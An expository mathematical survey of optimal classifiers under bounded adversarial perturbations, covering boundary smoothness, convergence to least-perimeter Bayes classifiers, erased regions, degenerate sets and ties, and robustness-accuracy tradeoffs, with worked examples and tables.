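For a convex region in the plane, the area that an ℓ∞ attacker can reach from just outside is approximately ε times the perimeter of the smallest upright rectangle containing the region. Rounding the corners of an upright square doesn't change this rectangle, so the reachable area stays approximately the same. Morris and colleagues therefore define smoothness relative to the norm, requiring a suitable normal vector that varies at a bounded rate along the boundary. Any ball of the norm meets this requirement, so an upright square counts as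 smooth under the ℓ∞ norm and has a bound of order ε.

A round disc fails the same test. Its ℓ∞ normal vector jumps from (1, 1) to (1, −1) at the rightmost point, with similar jumps at the top, bottom and left, so only the bound of order √ε applies. A rough calculation shows why the disc's boundary moves by more than order ε. Slicing a cap of depth h off the top lowers the surrounding rectangle by h, which reduces the added risk from the attack by order εh. The cap has an area of order h^(3/2) and a density gap of order h, so removing it increases the ordinary risk by order h^(5/2). These two changes balance when h is of order ε^(2/3). Under an ℓ∞ attack, the optimal region therefore tends to have flat sides parallel to the axes, even when the Bayes region is round.

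### When there are several Bayes classifiers

The distance bounds assume a single Bayes classifier, but there are many when the tie set has positive probability. Bungert and Stinson (2024) proved in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that, under certain conditions, the adversarial optimum approaches a Bayes classifier with the least perimeter as ε tends to 0.

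This happens because the adversarial risk is the ordinary risk plus ε times a perimeter. All Bayes classifiers have the same ordinary risk, so for small ε their adversarial risks differ only because of their perimeters. A classifier that is not close to any Bayes classifier has a higher ordinary risk by a fixed amount, which a reduction of order ε in the perimeter term cannot offset.

For example, suppose the data are spread evenly over a large disc and the class densities vary continuously. Class 1 is more likely within distance 1 of the centre, class 0 is more likely beyond distance 2, and the two are equally likely in the ring between. Every labelling of the ring gives a Bayes classifier. The Bayes classifier with the shortest boundary labels the whole ring 0, so the optimal adversarial classifiers approach the one that assigns class 1 only to the disc of radius 1.

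To prove this in general, Bungert and Stinson first show that the nonlocal perimeter tends to an ordinary weighted perimeter as ε shrinks, in a sense strong enough that the sets minimising it converge too. For continuous densities the weight is ρ. They assume that the domain is bounded, that the densities are bounded and have bounded variation (which allows jumps), and that the total density stays above a positive constant. Any sequence of optimal rules with ε tending to 0 then has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier of least perimeter. If there is only one such classifier, the whole sequence converges to it. Convergence here means that the volume of the region where the optimal rule and the Bayes classifier disagree tends to 0, which is weaker than convergence in the Hausdorff distance. The theorem gives no rate.

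The theorem also requires what Bungert and Stinson call a source condition, which holds if the boundary is smooth and the densities are continuous. One of their examples shows what can go wrong when the densities jump. The densities on the line between −2 and 2, in sixteenths, are as follows.

| Interval | p0 | p1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 5 |

Every cut from −1 to 1, with label 1 on its right, is a Bayes classifier. Bungert and Stinson conclude that the cut at −1 has the least perimeter, computing a limiting value of 3/16 for it and 4/16 for all the others. But the cut at 0 has a lower adversarial risk than the cut at −1 when ε is 0.1 or smaller. At ε = 0.1, the risk is 0.275 for the cut at 0 and 0.281 for the cut at −1.

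The value 3/16 comes from cuts slightly to the left of −1, where there is no class 1 data within the attacker's reach. Such a cut must lie at least ε to the left of −1, which adds 3ε/16 to the ordinary risk and reduces the perimeter term by ε/16. The source condition must therefore fail here, because it requires that the sets used to achieve the least perimeter differ from the Bayes classifier by a volume much smaller than ε.

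### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

These results bear on an argument about whether a robust classifier must be inaccurate. Morris and colleagues set their bounds against a classification problem built by Tsipras and colleagues, in which no linear classifier has both a small ordinary risk and a small adversarial risk. For another problem, Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier satisfies

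(adversarial risk) + (ordinary risk)^γ ≥ 1

for some γ > 0. If γ were 1/2, for instance, an ordinary risk of 1% would force an adversarial risk of at least 90%. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the simplicity of the classifiers rather than to robustness itself.

Restricting the boundary to a straight line can create such a conflict with only three points in the plane. Suppose class 0 has points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), class 1 has a point at (0, 0.1), each point carries a third of the data, and ε = 0.2. A line that classifies all three correctly must pass below the class 1 point and above the other two. It is then within 0.2 of all three points, so its ordinary risk is 0 and its adversarial risk is 1. Any line with lower adversarial risk misclassifies at least one point even without an attack. If the boundary can instead be a small circle around the class 1 point, both risks are 0, because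 the classes are more than 1 apart.

Morris and colleagues allow the classifier to be any measurable set, which is the main assumption that separates their result from those for linear classifiers. Under this assumption and their conditions on the data, a small attack moves the boundary only a small distance. They measure accuracy by this distance, whereas Tsipras and colleagues and Nakkiran compare error rates. For a smooth boundary, a small shift also means a small loss of ordinary accuracy, because a shift of order ε raises the ordinary risk only by order ε², as in one dimension. For the disc, the increase is 0.0007 at ε = 0.05 and 0.0036 at ε = 0.1.

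The size of the attack also matters. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, for an attack of a fixed and sufficiently large size, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The theorem is consistent with a bound that is informative only for small ε. In the disc example at ε = 0.2, even though regions of any shape are allowed, the rule with the least adversarial risk misclassifies a third of the data without an attack, compared with a quarter for the Bayes classifier.

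## Regions forced into a single class

An optimal adversarial rule sometimes gives one label to a region where the Bayes classifier uses two, as with the disc that vanished at ε ≈ 0.178. Whether it does so usually depends on how much data of each class lies in and around the region. But in one dimension, if a rule gives an interval no longer than 2ε a different label from its surroundings, an adversary can move any data point in the interval out of it. We can therefore always give the interval the label of its surroundings without raising the adversarial risk.

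### Pieces too short to protect anything

Suppose A contains the interval from a to b, with label 0 on both sides and b − a ≤ 2ε. Every point of the interval is within ε of one of its ends, so the attacker can push every class 1 point out of it. (If the interval is exactly 2ε long and includes its ends, the midpoint is safe, but a single point has no mass when class 1 has a density.)

Changing the label of the interval to 0 leaves the class 1 term of the risk unchanged. The class 1 points inside were already errors under attack, and they stay errors. Any class 1 point elsewhere that could reach the interval was also already an error, because it either had label 0 or lay in another piece of A, with a stretch labelled 0 between it and the interval. The class 0 term cannot increase, because A is now smaller. By the same argument with the classes exchanged, we can fill a short gap in A.

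This relabelling works for any rule, optimal or not. If a rule has finitely many pieces, we can relabel the short ones one at a time. Each step joins three pieces into one, so the process ends with every piece longer than 2ε. The result can depend on the order. Suppose ε = 0.6 and a rule assigns label 0 below 0, label 1 from 0 to 1, label 0 from 1 to 2, and label 1 above 2. Relabelling the first short piece leaves a cut at 2, while relabelling the second leaves a cut at 0. Neither cut has a higher adversarial risk than the original rule, but one may have a lower risk than the other.

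Frank calls a set on the line regular of radius ε if the set and its complement both consist of intervals longer than 2ε. Her search for endpoints relies on the theorem that every optimal rule has a regular version when both classes have densities. Relabelling short pieces one at a time does not prove this theorem, because a rule may have infinitely many of them.

Frank instead removes all the short pieces of A at once, which gives a smaller optimal rule A1. Separately, she fills all the short gaps, which gives a larger optimal rule A2. The points in A2 but not in A1 form a degenerate set, so they can take either label. She assigns label 1 to the parts of this set that touch a piece of A1 and label 0 to the rest. Every piece of the new rule then contains an interval longer than 2ε that already had its label.

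### Opening and closing

The earlier repair, expanding A and then shrinking the result, does the same thing in higher dimensions and is called the closing of A. Shrinking first and then expanding, (A^−ε)^ε, gives the opening of A, the union of all balls of radius ε that fit inside A.

As shown earlier, neither operation raises the adversarial risk. Bungert and colleagues write this risk in terms of the expanded and shrunken sets. A class 1 point is safe exactly when it lies in A^−ε, so

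R^ε(A) = P0(A^ε) + (share of class 1) − P1(A^−ε).

Closing leaves A^ε unchanged, and opening leaves A^−ε unchanged.

The formula extends the result for short pieces to long, narrow ones. If a connected piece of A contains no ball of radius ε, removing it does not change A^−ε, because every ball inside A lies in a single piece. In the plane, we can therefore relabel a separate ribbon narrower than 2ε without raising the risk, however long it is and however much data it holds.

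Opening also trims thin parts attached to thick ones. It removes the bar of a dumbbell if the bar is narrower than 2ε, and it rounds the corners of a square when the attacker's reach is a disc. The tip of each corner retreats by 0.41ε, which is 0.004 at ε = 0.01. The optimal boundary can retreat much further, by about 0.11 in the earlier estimate for a corner at the same ε. Opening doesn't use the densities, so it can't produce improvements that involve giving up some protected data.

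If A is optimal, neither operation can lower its risk. Bungert and colleagues deduce that every set B between the opening and the closing of A is also optimal. The expansion of B lies between the expansions of the opening and the closing, which contain the same class 0 mass, since otherwise the opening would have a lower risk than A. Similarly, the shrunken versions of the opening and the closing contain the same class 1 mass. B therefore has the same risk as A.

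### Why wider regions disappear too

A piece longer than 2ε protects some data, but it may expose more. Let a piece of A run from a to b, with gaps longer than 2ε on either side. Comparing the risk with and without the piece, Frank finds that keeping it is at least as good as removing it exactly when

∫_{a+ε}^{b−ε} p1 dx ≥ ∫_{a−ε}^{b+ε} p0 dx.

The left side is the class 1 mass that the piece protects, and the right side is the class 0 mass it exposes. The protected stretch is 4ε shorter than the exposed one.

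An island shows how wide a region must be to survive. Suppose the data have constant density, η = 1/2 − δ on a stretch of width w, and η = 1/2 + δ for a long way on both sides. The Bayes classifier labels the island 0 and its surroundings 1. A rule that keeps the island protects the class 0 data in its central part, of width w − 2ε. It exposes the class 1 data inside the island and within ε of it. With the classes exchanged, the test becomes

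(1/2 + δ)(w − 2ε) ≥ (1/2 − δ)w + (1/2 + δ)2ε,

which simplifies to

ε ≤ δw / (1 + 2δ).

Moving the island's edges cannot lower the risk. A shift of up to ε in either direction changes the protected mass and the exposed mass by the same amount, so the risk stays the same, and a larger shift raises it. Above the limit, the optimal rule therefore labels everything 1.

| δ | η on the island and around it | Narrowest island kept | Largest ε at which it survives | Ordinary error rate on the island, kept and erased |
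|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 4ε | w/4 | 0% and 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 7ε | w/7 | 30% and 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 22ε | w/22 | 45% and 55% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 102ε | w/102 | 49% and 51% |

Even with certain labels, an island must be 4ε wide to be kept, twice the 2ε minimum for a piece. The required width grows without limit as the classes become harder to tell apart, because a rule gains little by distinguishing them but still incurs adversarial errors near two boundaries. Removing such an island also reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly.

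Density matters less than one might expect when the data around an island are denser than the data on it. In one of Frank's examples, all the data on an island of width 1/2 belong to class 0, and all the data around it belong to class 1 and are three times as dense. The optimal classifier still labels part of the island 0 for ε up to 1/8, again a quarter of the island's width. It moves each edge of the class 0 region inwards by ε, so that the attacker can't move any class 1 point into that region.

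If the island is instead three times as dense as its surroundings, pushing each edge outwards by ε works better. This protects the island's whole mass of 3w and exposes a class 1 mass of 4ε, so the optimal rule keeps the island until ε = 3w/4. At ε = 0.6w, for example, the island is only 1.67ε wide, but the optimal rule keeps it inside a piece 3.67ε wide. The 2ε minimum therefore applies to the pieces of the adversarial rule, and a Bayes region narrower than 2ε can still survive if it holds enough data to justify widening it.

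### On the line, the number of pieces cannot grow

The test for keeping a piece gets harder to pass as ε grows, since the piece protects less data and exposes more. Frank uses this to show that a stronger attack never leads to more pieces. Her theorem assumes that

- both classes have densities on the line;
- the data fill a single interval;
- both classes are possible at almost every data point, so that η is almost never 0 or 1.

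For two radii ε1 < ε2, a regular optimal rule for ε2 has no more pieces with label 1, and no more pieces with label 0, than a regular optimal rule for ε1. This count includes only pieces within the attacker's reach of the data. The one trivial exception occurs when both constant rules are optimal at ε1. They are then also optimal at ε2, so one could choose "all 0" for ε1 and "all 1" for ε2.

To see why, suppose the rule for ε2 had a piece labelled 1 in the middle of a region that the rule for ε1 labels 0. The piece passes the test at ε2 and would pass by a wider margin at ε1. Adding it to the rule for ε1 would therefore lower that rule's risk, which is impossible because the rule is optimal. Frank's full proof also handles pieces close to a boundary or to the end of the data.

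Every label 1 piece of the second rule must therefore overlap a label 1 piece of the first. Two label 1 pieces of the second rule can't overlap the same piece of the first, because the gap between them would be a label 0 piece inside a region that the first rule labels 1, which the same argument rules out. So the second rule has no more label 1 pieces than the first. Exchanging the labels proves the same bound for label 0 pieces.

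The second assumption excludes pieces that add nothing to the adversarial risk. Suppose η = 0.3 wherever there are data, but the data have a gap of width 10. Labelling everything 0 is optimal at every ε. At ε = 1, another rule assigns label 1 to an interval of length 3 in the middle of the gap, where the adversary cannot move any data point. This rule is also regular and optimal, but it has one more piece labelled 1.

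In the plane, the number of pieces can grow even without such a hole. Suppose the data have constant density and class 1 is more likely, by the same δ, on two large discs and on a long, thin bridge of width w between them. Away from its ends, the bridge behaves like the island on the line, so a weak attack leaves it in place and the region labelled 1 stays in one piece. Once ε exceeds δw/(1 + 2δ) by some margin, the optimal rule erases most of the bridge. The discs survive because they are much wider, so the region labelled 1 splits in two.

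### What remains of regularity in higher dimensions

Frank shows that in higher dimensions, when the classes have densities, any optimal rule differs only on a degenerate set from its opening, whose label 1 region is a union of balls of radius ε. It also differs only on a degenerate set from its closing, whose label 0 region is a union of such balls. Awasthi and colleagues had shown that some optimal rules have regions of this form, and Frank relates every optimal rule to rules of this form.

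On the line, one regular rule has both properties, but in the plane there may be no such rule. The earlier example has four points at the corners of a square, with open balls and class 1 at two opposite corners. A rule with risk 0 must give each corner's disc the label of that corner's class. Whichever label the centre of the square has, it then lies in a passage between two discs with the other label, and the passage is too narrow to fit a disc of radius ε. Bungert and colleagues calculate that balls touching the boundary from both sides can have a radius of at most 0.41ε in this example.

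Alternating between opening and closing does not solve the problem. Bungert and colleagues give the example of two discs of radius ε that touch at one point. Closing their union fills the two curved triangles beside the point of contact, since no outside disc of radius ε can reach into them. Opening the result removes both triangles again, because no inside disc of that radius can reach into them either.

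Bungert and colleagues prove that if the attacker's reach is measured as a straight-line distance, then for every ε > 0 there is an optimal rule with a fairly smooth boundary. Near each of its points, the boundary is the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function, meaning that its slope changes by at most a constant times t^(1/3) over a distance t. The boundary therefore has no corners, where the slope would jump.

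Any boundary that runs between the opening and the closing of an optimal rule is also optimal, so in the proof Bungert and colleagues draw a smooth one, using smoothed versions of the distances to the two sets. This is difficult where the gap between the sets closes. There, balls of radius ε on either side allow the boundary to turn only slightly, and estimating how much it can turn gives the exponent 1/3.

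Bungert and colleagues leave open whether some optimal rule has a C^{1,1} boundary, whose slope changes at most in proportion to distance. Their theorem does not cover other norms, such as ℓ∞, and it guarantees smoothness for only one of the possibly many optimal rules. Morris and colleagues note that it is unknown whether a given optimal rule must be smooth at all. Frank leaves open what uniqueness up to degeneracy implies in more than one dimension.

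### The cost of many small regions

The likelier class may switch and then switch back in many places across a distribution. A classifier can either keep or erase each of these places, and Zhang and colleagues use this choice to find the largest loss an attacker can force, even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

Where η crosses 1/2 on a stretch of width h and differs from 1/2 by about h^β, using a single label adds a loss of about h^(β+1), and keeping both labels adds a loss of about ε. Every classifier's loss on such a stretch is therefore at least the smaller of these amounts, up to constant factors, and the losses add up across separate stretches that are each at least ε long.

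The island formula has the same crossover. If δ = h^β and w = h, the limit δw/(1 + 2δ) is close to h^(β+1) for small h.

The assumption that η lies within t of 1/2 with probability at most of order t^α limits the number of stretches. If there are M stretches of width about h, their total width Mh is at most of order h^(αβ), so M is at most of order h^(αβ−1). When αβ is below 1, narrower stretches can be more numerous, but erasing each one adds less error. The figures below are for β = 1, α = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

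| Width h | Possible number of stretches | Cheaper choice | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | erase | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 32 | erase | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 10 | either | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 3 | keep | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 1 | keep | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The total is largest where erasing and keeping incur the same loss, at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). This gives the worst-case rate stated earlier, ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)), which is ε^(3/4) here. The hardest stretches are about a hundred times as wide as the attacker's reach, so the 2ε minimum for pieces does not affect them.

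The Bayes classifier keeps every stretch, however narrow. In the first row, its loss is about 0.0001 on each of 100 stretches, or 0.01 in total, while a rule that erases the stretches has a loss of about 0.000001.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that this rate is an upper bound, up to a constant, for every distribution satisfying their assumptions. They obtain this bound with a classifier that fits a polynomial to the data in each of many small cells. When data are plentiful and η is equally smooth in every direction, they choose cells about ε^(1/(β+1)) wide. In the example, the cells are about 0.01 wide, so the classifier smooths over most of the finer changes in which class is more likely.

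If αβ = 1 and β is above 1, the assumptions allow a few stretches at every width. Keeping a stretch gives the lower loss at about log(1/ε) widths, counted by repeated halving, and each of these widths adds a loss of order ε, so the worst-case loss is of order ε log(1/ε). If αβ is above 1, narrow stretches are too rare to matter, and the loss is of order ε.

These rates are for a worst-case distribution chosen separately for each ε, with stretches whose width depends on ε. For a fixed distribution on the line, the loss is at most proportional to ε if the density is bounded and the likelier class changes at only finitely many points, because the Bayes classifier then has only finitely many boundary points to attack.

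## Ties: where the optimal rule leaves the label free

The Bayes classifier can assign either label to any point in a region without data or on the tie set, where both classes are equally likely, whatever labels the neighbouring points have. With an attacker, the labels of tied points can't always be chosen independently, because two rules can both have the lowest possible adversarial risk while a mixture of the two has a much higher one.

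Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, considers a problem where both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε around the origin. With equal class weights, labelling everything 1 misclassifies only class 0, so the risk is 1/2. Labelling everything 0 has the same risk, and no rule does better. The attacker can move each point by at most ε, so no point ends up more than 2ε from the origin, and an optimal rule can assign any labels beyond that distance. Within that distance, an optimal rule must use a single label. For example, if a rule labels everything 1 except the origin, the attacker can move every class 1 point to the origin and keep every class 0 point away from it, which raises the risk to 1.

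### Degenerate sets and genuine ties

Frank introduced definitions that separate these two situations. A set D is degenerate for an optimal rule A if the rule stays optimal however we label the points of D. In symbols, every measurable set E with A \ D ⊆ E ⊆ A ∪ D must also be optimal.

Two optimal rules A1 and A2 are equivalent up to degeneracy if every measurable set between A1 ∩ A2 and A1 ∪ A2 is optimal. The points where they disagree then form a degenerate set. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal rules are equivalent in this sense; otherwise, there is a genuine tie.

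In the ball example, "label everything 1" is equivalent to "label 1 only within 2ε of the origin". But "label everything 1" is not equivalent to "label everything 0", because some rules between them have a risk of 1.

How much can a mixture cost? Unions and intersections of optimal rules are optimal, so it is enough to consider two optimal rules with A1 inside A2. Let m be their risk. Any rule E between them exposes no more class 0 points than A2 does, and no more class 1 points than A1 does. Therefore

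R^ε(E) ≤ P0(A2^ε) + P1((A1^c)^ε) = m + [P0(A2^ε) − P0(A1^ε)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the class 0 errors of the two rules under attack. When the data have densities and the rules differ on an interval or a solid region, a mixture that alternates finely enough between the labels comes arbitrarily close to this bound. Two such rules are equivalent only if they make the same class 0 errors under attack, apart from a set of probability zero.

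### Tests for uniqueness

For data with densities and any ε > 0, Frank proves that the following statements are equivalent:

- the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy;
- P0(A^ε) has the same value for every optimal rule A, or P1((A^c)^ε) does;
- some optimal attack leaves no mass at points where η* = 1/2.

The extra risk from mixing explains why P0(A^ε) matters. We can check either class, because their errors add up to the same minimum risk for every optimal rule.

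As shown earlier, optimal rules can disagree on the attacked data only where η* = 1/2, so if no mass lies there, they all make the same errors under attack. If there is mass there, the two threshold rules built from η̂ are not equivalent, because their class 0 errors differ by the class 0 mass at η* = 1/2, which is half of the total mass there.

Frank shows that a particular pair of optimal rules is equivalent exactly when an optimal attack puts no mass where they disagree. The label is therefore free in a region that receives no attacked data, just as the Bayes classifier's label is free in a region with no data. Attacked data with equal class densities create a genuine tie, whereas equal densities in the original data never prevent us from mixing Bayes classifiers.

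For the two normal classes with the same spread, η* is 1/2 only at the cut when ε is less than half the distance between the means. The cut has no mass, so the optimal rule is unique up to degeneracy. For larger ε, η* equals the weight of class 1 everywhere, so there is a tie only if the two classes have equal weights.

| Data on the line | Values of ε with a genuine tie | Some of the tied rules |
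|---|---|---|
| Normal classes, same spread, equal weights | half the distance between the means or more | all 0 and all 1 |
| Normal classes, same spread, unequal weights | none | none |
| Normal classes, same mean, spreads 1 and 2, equal weights | none | none |
| The same, but class 1 has the smaller spread and 40% of the data | about 0.106 | an interval and all 0 |
| Straight-line densities from the earlier example | about 0.225 | a cut and all 1 |

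Frank observes that when the classes have unequal shares, uniqueness often fails at only a few values of ε, but does not fully explain why. Part of the reason is that the risk of a rule with a boundary usually rises with ε, while the risk of a constant rule does not. The two risks can then be equal at only one value of ε.

Frank proved that, when the data have densities, the distinction also determines whether training with convex losses reliably leads to an optimal rule.

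### A jump that leaves the cut free

One of Frank's examples has a tie at every ε > 0, even though its Bayes classifier is unique. The data are uniform on [−1, 1], and η jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at 0. The densities are p0 = 3/8 and p1 = 1/8 to the left of 0, and the values are swapped to the right. The Bayes classifier assigns label 0 to the left of 0 and label 1 to the right, and its risk is 1/4.

Now put the cut at y, anywhere between −ε and ε. The attacker can cause errors on the class 0 points above y − ε and the class 1 points below y + ε. These masses are

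P0(A^ε) = 1/8 + (3/8)(ε − y) and P1((A^c)^ε) = 1/8 + (3/8)(ε + y),

so the adversarial risk is 1/4 + 3ε/4 for every y in this range. Moving the cut to the right by a small δ protects 3δ/8 of class 0 and exposes 3δ/8 of class 1. Beyond ε, the trade becomes unfavourable, because the cut then protects class 0 points where their density is only 1/8.

Both constant rules have a risk of 1/2, so the cuts are optimal when ε is at most 1/3, and the constant rules are optimal when ε is at least 1/3. In each range, more than one rule is optimal.

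At ε = 0.2, the cuts at −0.2 and 0.2 both have a risk of 0.40. If the rule with the cut at 0.2 also gives label 1 to the single point −0.2, the attacker can now move the class 0 points between −0.4 and 0 to that point. These points have a mass of 0.15, so the risk rises to 0.55, which is higher than a constant rule's. By the bound on mixtures, no labelling of the interval between the two cuts has a higher risk than this one.

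An optimal attack creates the tie by moving the class 0 data between −2ε and 0 right by ε, and the class 1 data between 0 and 2ε left by ε. Each group then fills the interval from −ε to ε with density 3/8, so η* = 1/2 there. At ε = 0.2, the tied mass is 0.30, and half of it is the 0.15 loss from the mixture.

The attack treats the rest of the data on the left as follows. It stretches the class 0 data between −1 and −2ε evenly over the interval from −1 to −ε, and squeezes the class 1 data between −1 and 0 into the same interval. No point moves further than ε. The result is

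η* = 1/(4 − 6ε) between −1 and −ε,

with a mirror image on the right. This is 0.36 at ε = 0.2 and reaches 1/2 at ε = 1/3. At that radius, all the attacked data are tied, and the constant rules become optimal too.

In the original data, η always differs from 1/2 by at least 1/4. Such a gap is called Massart's noise condition, and it makes learning from samples easier. Frank points out that the data produced by any optimal attack on this data cannot satisfy the condition.

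A continuous η can produce the same tie. Suppose η rises linearly from 1/4 to 3/4 between −w and w, where w is less than 1/3. With uniform data, an endpoint a must satisfy η(a − ε) + η(a + ε) = 1. If ε is at most w, the only solution is a = 0, so the optimal cut is unique. If ε is between w and 1/3, every cut from −(ε − w) to ε − w is optimal. For w = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the optimal cuts run from −0.15 to 0.15.

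Frank hopes that the adversarial Bayes classifier will be unique up to degeneracy for small enough ε if the Bayes classifier is unique and the data are regular enough. The smoothed example is consistent with this, but Frank leaves the general conditions open.

### Where degenerate sets can lie

Frank shows that if the data have densities, the ball of radius ε around a data point lies entirely within a degenerate set D with probability zero. If we label all of D 1 and then change a fine scattering of its points to 0, an adversary can still move class 0 points to label 1 almost everywhere it could before, so they are no safer. But it can now also move any class 1 point whose ball lies inside D to label 0, which it could not do before. If such points had positive probability, the change would raise the risk, and D would not be degenerate. The same argument with the labels exchanged covers class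 0.

On the line, Frank proves four more precise facts for data with densities:

- A degenerate interval that lies within the support of the data has length at most 2ε.
- The pieces of an optimal rule that have length at most 2ε, with either label, all lie in a degenerate set.
- The union of countably many degenerate sets is degenerate.
- If the data fill a single interval and η is almost never 0 or 1, a degenerate set can contain only boundary points of the rule and points at least ε away from the data.

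The statement about unions means that if we can freely relabel each of two degenerate regions while leaving the other alone, we can also relabel both at once. If D is degenerate, so is its closing (D^ε)^−ε. On the line, the closing fills any gap of at most 2ε between two parts of D.

Frank uses this property to prove the last of the four facts. Within ε of the data, two degenerate points at most 2ε apart would belong to a whole degenerate interval. If the rule assigns label 1 on both sides of that interval, giving the interval label 0 would expose class 1 points in and around it that label 1 would keep safe. The risk can stay the same only if class 1 is absent there, which contradicts the assumption that both classes occur almost everywhere. If the two sides have different labels, comparing the two ways of labeling the interval again shows that one class must be absent from some stretch of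 the data.

Under the assumptions of that last fact, equivalent rules differ only where there are no data or at isolated boundary points, so they all have the same ordinary risk. In one dimension, then, equivalent rules can have different ordinary risks only if the class is certain in some places or the data have gaps.

### A free interval where the class is certain

Frank's earlier example of a class 0 island among denser class 1 data shows the first situation. Class 0 has density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, so it makes up 10% of the data. Class 1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. The classes do not overlap, so the Bayes risk is 0.

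For ε up to 1/8, the optimal rule keeps a narrowed island and has an adversarial risk of 4ε/5. This risk reaches 0.1 at ε = 1/8, and from there on labelling everything 1 is optimal.

When ε is between 1/8 and 1/4, giving label 0 to any subset S of the interval from −1/4 + ε to 1/4 − ε leaves the adversarial risk at 0.1, so the whole interval is degenerate. Label 0 on S exposes no class 1 points, because they are all at least ε away from the interval. It also protects no class 0 points, because the interval is at most 2ε long and the attacker can push them out of it. The only exception is the point 0 when ε = 1/8.

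The choice does affect the ordinary risk. Labelling everything 1 misclassifies all of class 0, while giving the free interval label 0 correctly classifies the class 0 points inside it, which have mass (1/5)(1/2 − 2ε) = (1 − 4ε)/10.

| ε | Free interval | Adversarial risk | Ordinary risk, all labelled 1 | Ordinary risk, free interval labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.125 to 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
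| 0.15 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | the point 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Frank's paper gives the difference as (2/5)(1 − 4ε), or about 1/5 near ε = 1/8. That is impossible with these densities, because class 0 has only a tenth of the data. The correct difference is a quarter of that, (1/10)(1 − 4ε).

The optimal rule in this example is unique up to degeneracy, which we can confirm with an attack. The attack moves the class 1 data on each side inwards by ε, the left half of the class 0 data left by ε, and the right half right by ε. All the class 0 data then lie among class 1 data that are three times as dense, so η* is 3/4 there and no mass is tied. No attacked data land inside the free interval.

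The test requires only one optimal attack without tied mass. Requiring every optimal attack to have none would be too strict, as this example shows. The attacker could instead pair each class 0 point at −s, for s between 0 and 1/4, with a class 1 point at −1/4 − s/3, and move both to their midpoint. Doing the same on the right ties 0.2 of the data at η* = 1/2. This attack also achieves the maximum Bayes risk of 0.1, although the optimal rule is unique up to degeneracy.

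### A free interval between gaps in the data

In another of Frank's examples, both classes occur wherever there are data, but the data form three separate blocks. With ε = 1, the masses are as follows.

| Block | Class 0 | Class 1 | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.2 |

An optimal rule assigns label 1 below −0.5 and label 0 above. It protects class 1 in the left block and class 0 in the right block, and its adversarial risk is 0.36. From any point in the middle block, the attacker can reach label 1 by moving one step left or label 0 by moving one step right, so all the data there fail under attack, whatever labels the rule gives the block itself. Points in the outer blocks can reach at most the edge of the middle block, so relabelling it does not affect them.

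The middle block, which contains a fifth of the data, is degenerate. Labeling it 0 gives an ordinary risk of 0.20, equal to the Bayes risk, while labeling it 1 gives 0.32.

### Isolated points and the chessboard

In the four-point example of Bungert and colleagues, the classes alternate around the corners of a square. This example has a genuine tie only if the balls are closed. With open balls, the optimal rules differ only outside the four balls, where any labelling works, so all these rules are equivalent up to degeneracy.

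When the balls are closed, neighbouring ones touch at the midpoints of the sides. Whichever label a midpoint gets, it exposes the neighbouring corner of the other class. An optimal rule must therefore give all four midpoints the same label, so that only one class fails. If a rule labels everything 1, changing just one midpoint to 0 exposes a class 1 corner and raises the risk to 3/4. If the top and bottom midpoints have label 1 and the left and right ones have label 0, all four corners fail.

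Bungert and colleagues suspected that many of the same problems can occur with smooth densities. The example of normal classes with equal weights confirms that genuine ties can occur with such densities.

Isolated points also cause trouble for the definition of equivalence. Frank gives an example with half of the data at −ε, all class 0, and half at ε, all class 1. Closed balls touch at 0, so the optimal risk is 1/2. Consider three optimal rules:

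- label 1 above 0, and label 0 at 0 and below;
- label 1 at 0 and above, and label 0 below;
- label 1 everywhere.

The two cuts differ only at the point 0, so no other rule lies between them and they are equivalent. The cut that includes 0 is also equivalent to labelling everything 1, because both rules fail on class 0 however we label the points below 0. But the cut that excludes 0 is not equivalent to labelling everything 1. If we add the point −ε to its label 1 region, the attacker can raise the risk to 1 by leaving the class 0 data where they are and moving the class 1 data to 0.

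Equivalence is therefore not transitive in this example, though it always is when the data have densities. Frank suggests that for data without densities, one could instead call two optimal rules equivalent when an optimal attack puts no mass where they disagree. The attack in this example moves everything to 0, so the two cuts would not be equivalent under this definition.

### Choosing among equally robust rules

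If several rules have the same adversarial risk, it makes sense to prefer the one with the lowest ordinary risk. On a degenerate set, we can choose each label separately, so the best label at each point is that of the likelier class. In a genuine tie, we have to compare complete rules. In the jump example, a cut at y has an ordinary risk of 1/4 + |y|/4, so the cut at 0 is best.

| Example | ε | Adversarial risk | Ordinary risk of the optimal rules | Bayes risk |
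|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.250 to 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Jump | 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.250 to 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Straight-line densities | 0.225 | 0.333 | 0.224 or 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Certain class | 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.060 to 0.100 | 0 |
| Three blocks | 1 | 0.360 | 0.200 to 0.320 | 0.200 |

Choosing the most accurate of the tied rules removes the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in the jump and three-block examples, but not where the class is certain. There, at ε = 0.15, the rule must assign label 1 to the outer parts of the class 0 region to protect the class 1 data beside them. This lowers accuracy by 0.06.

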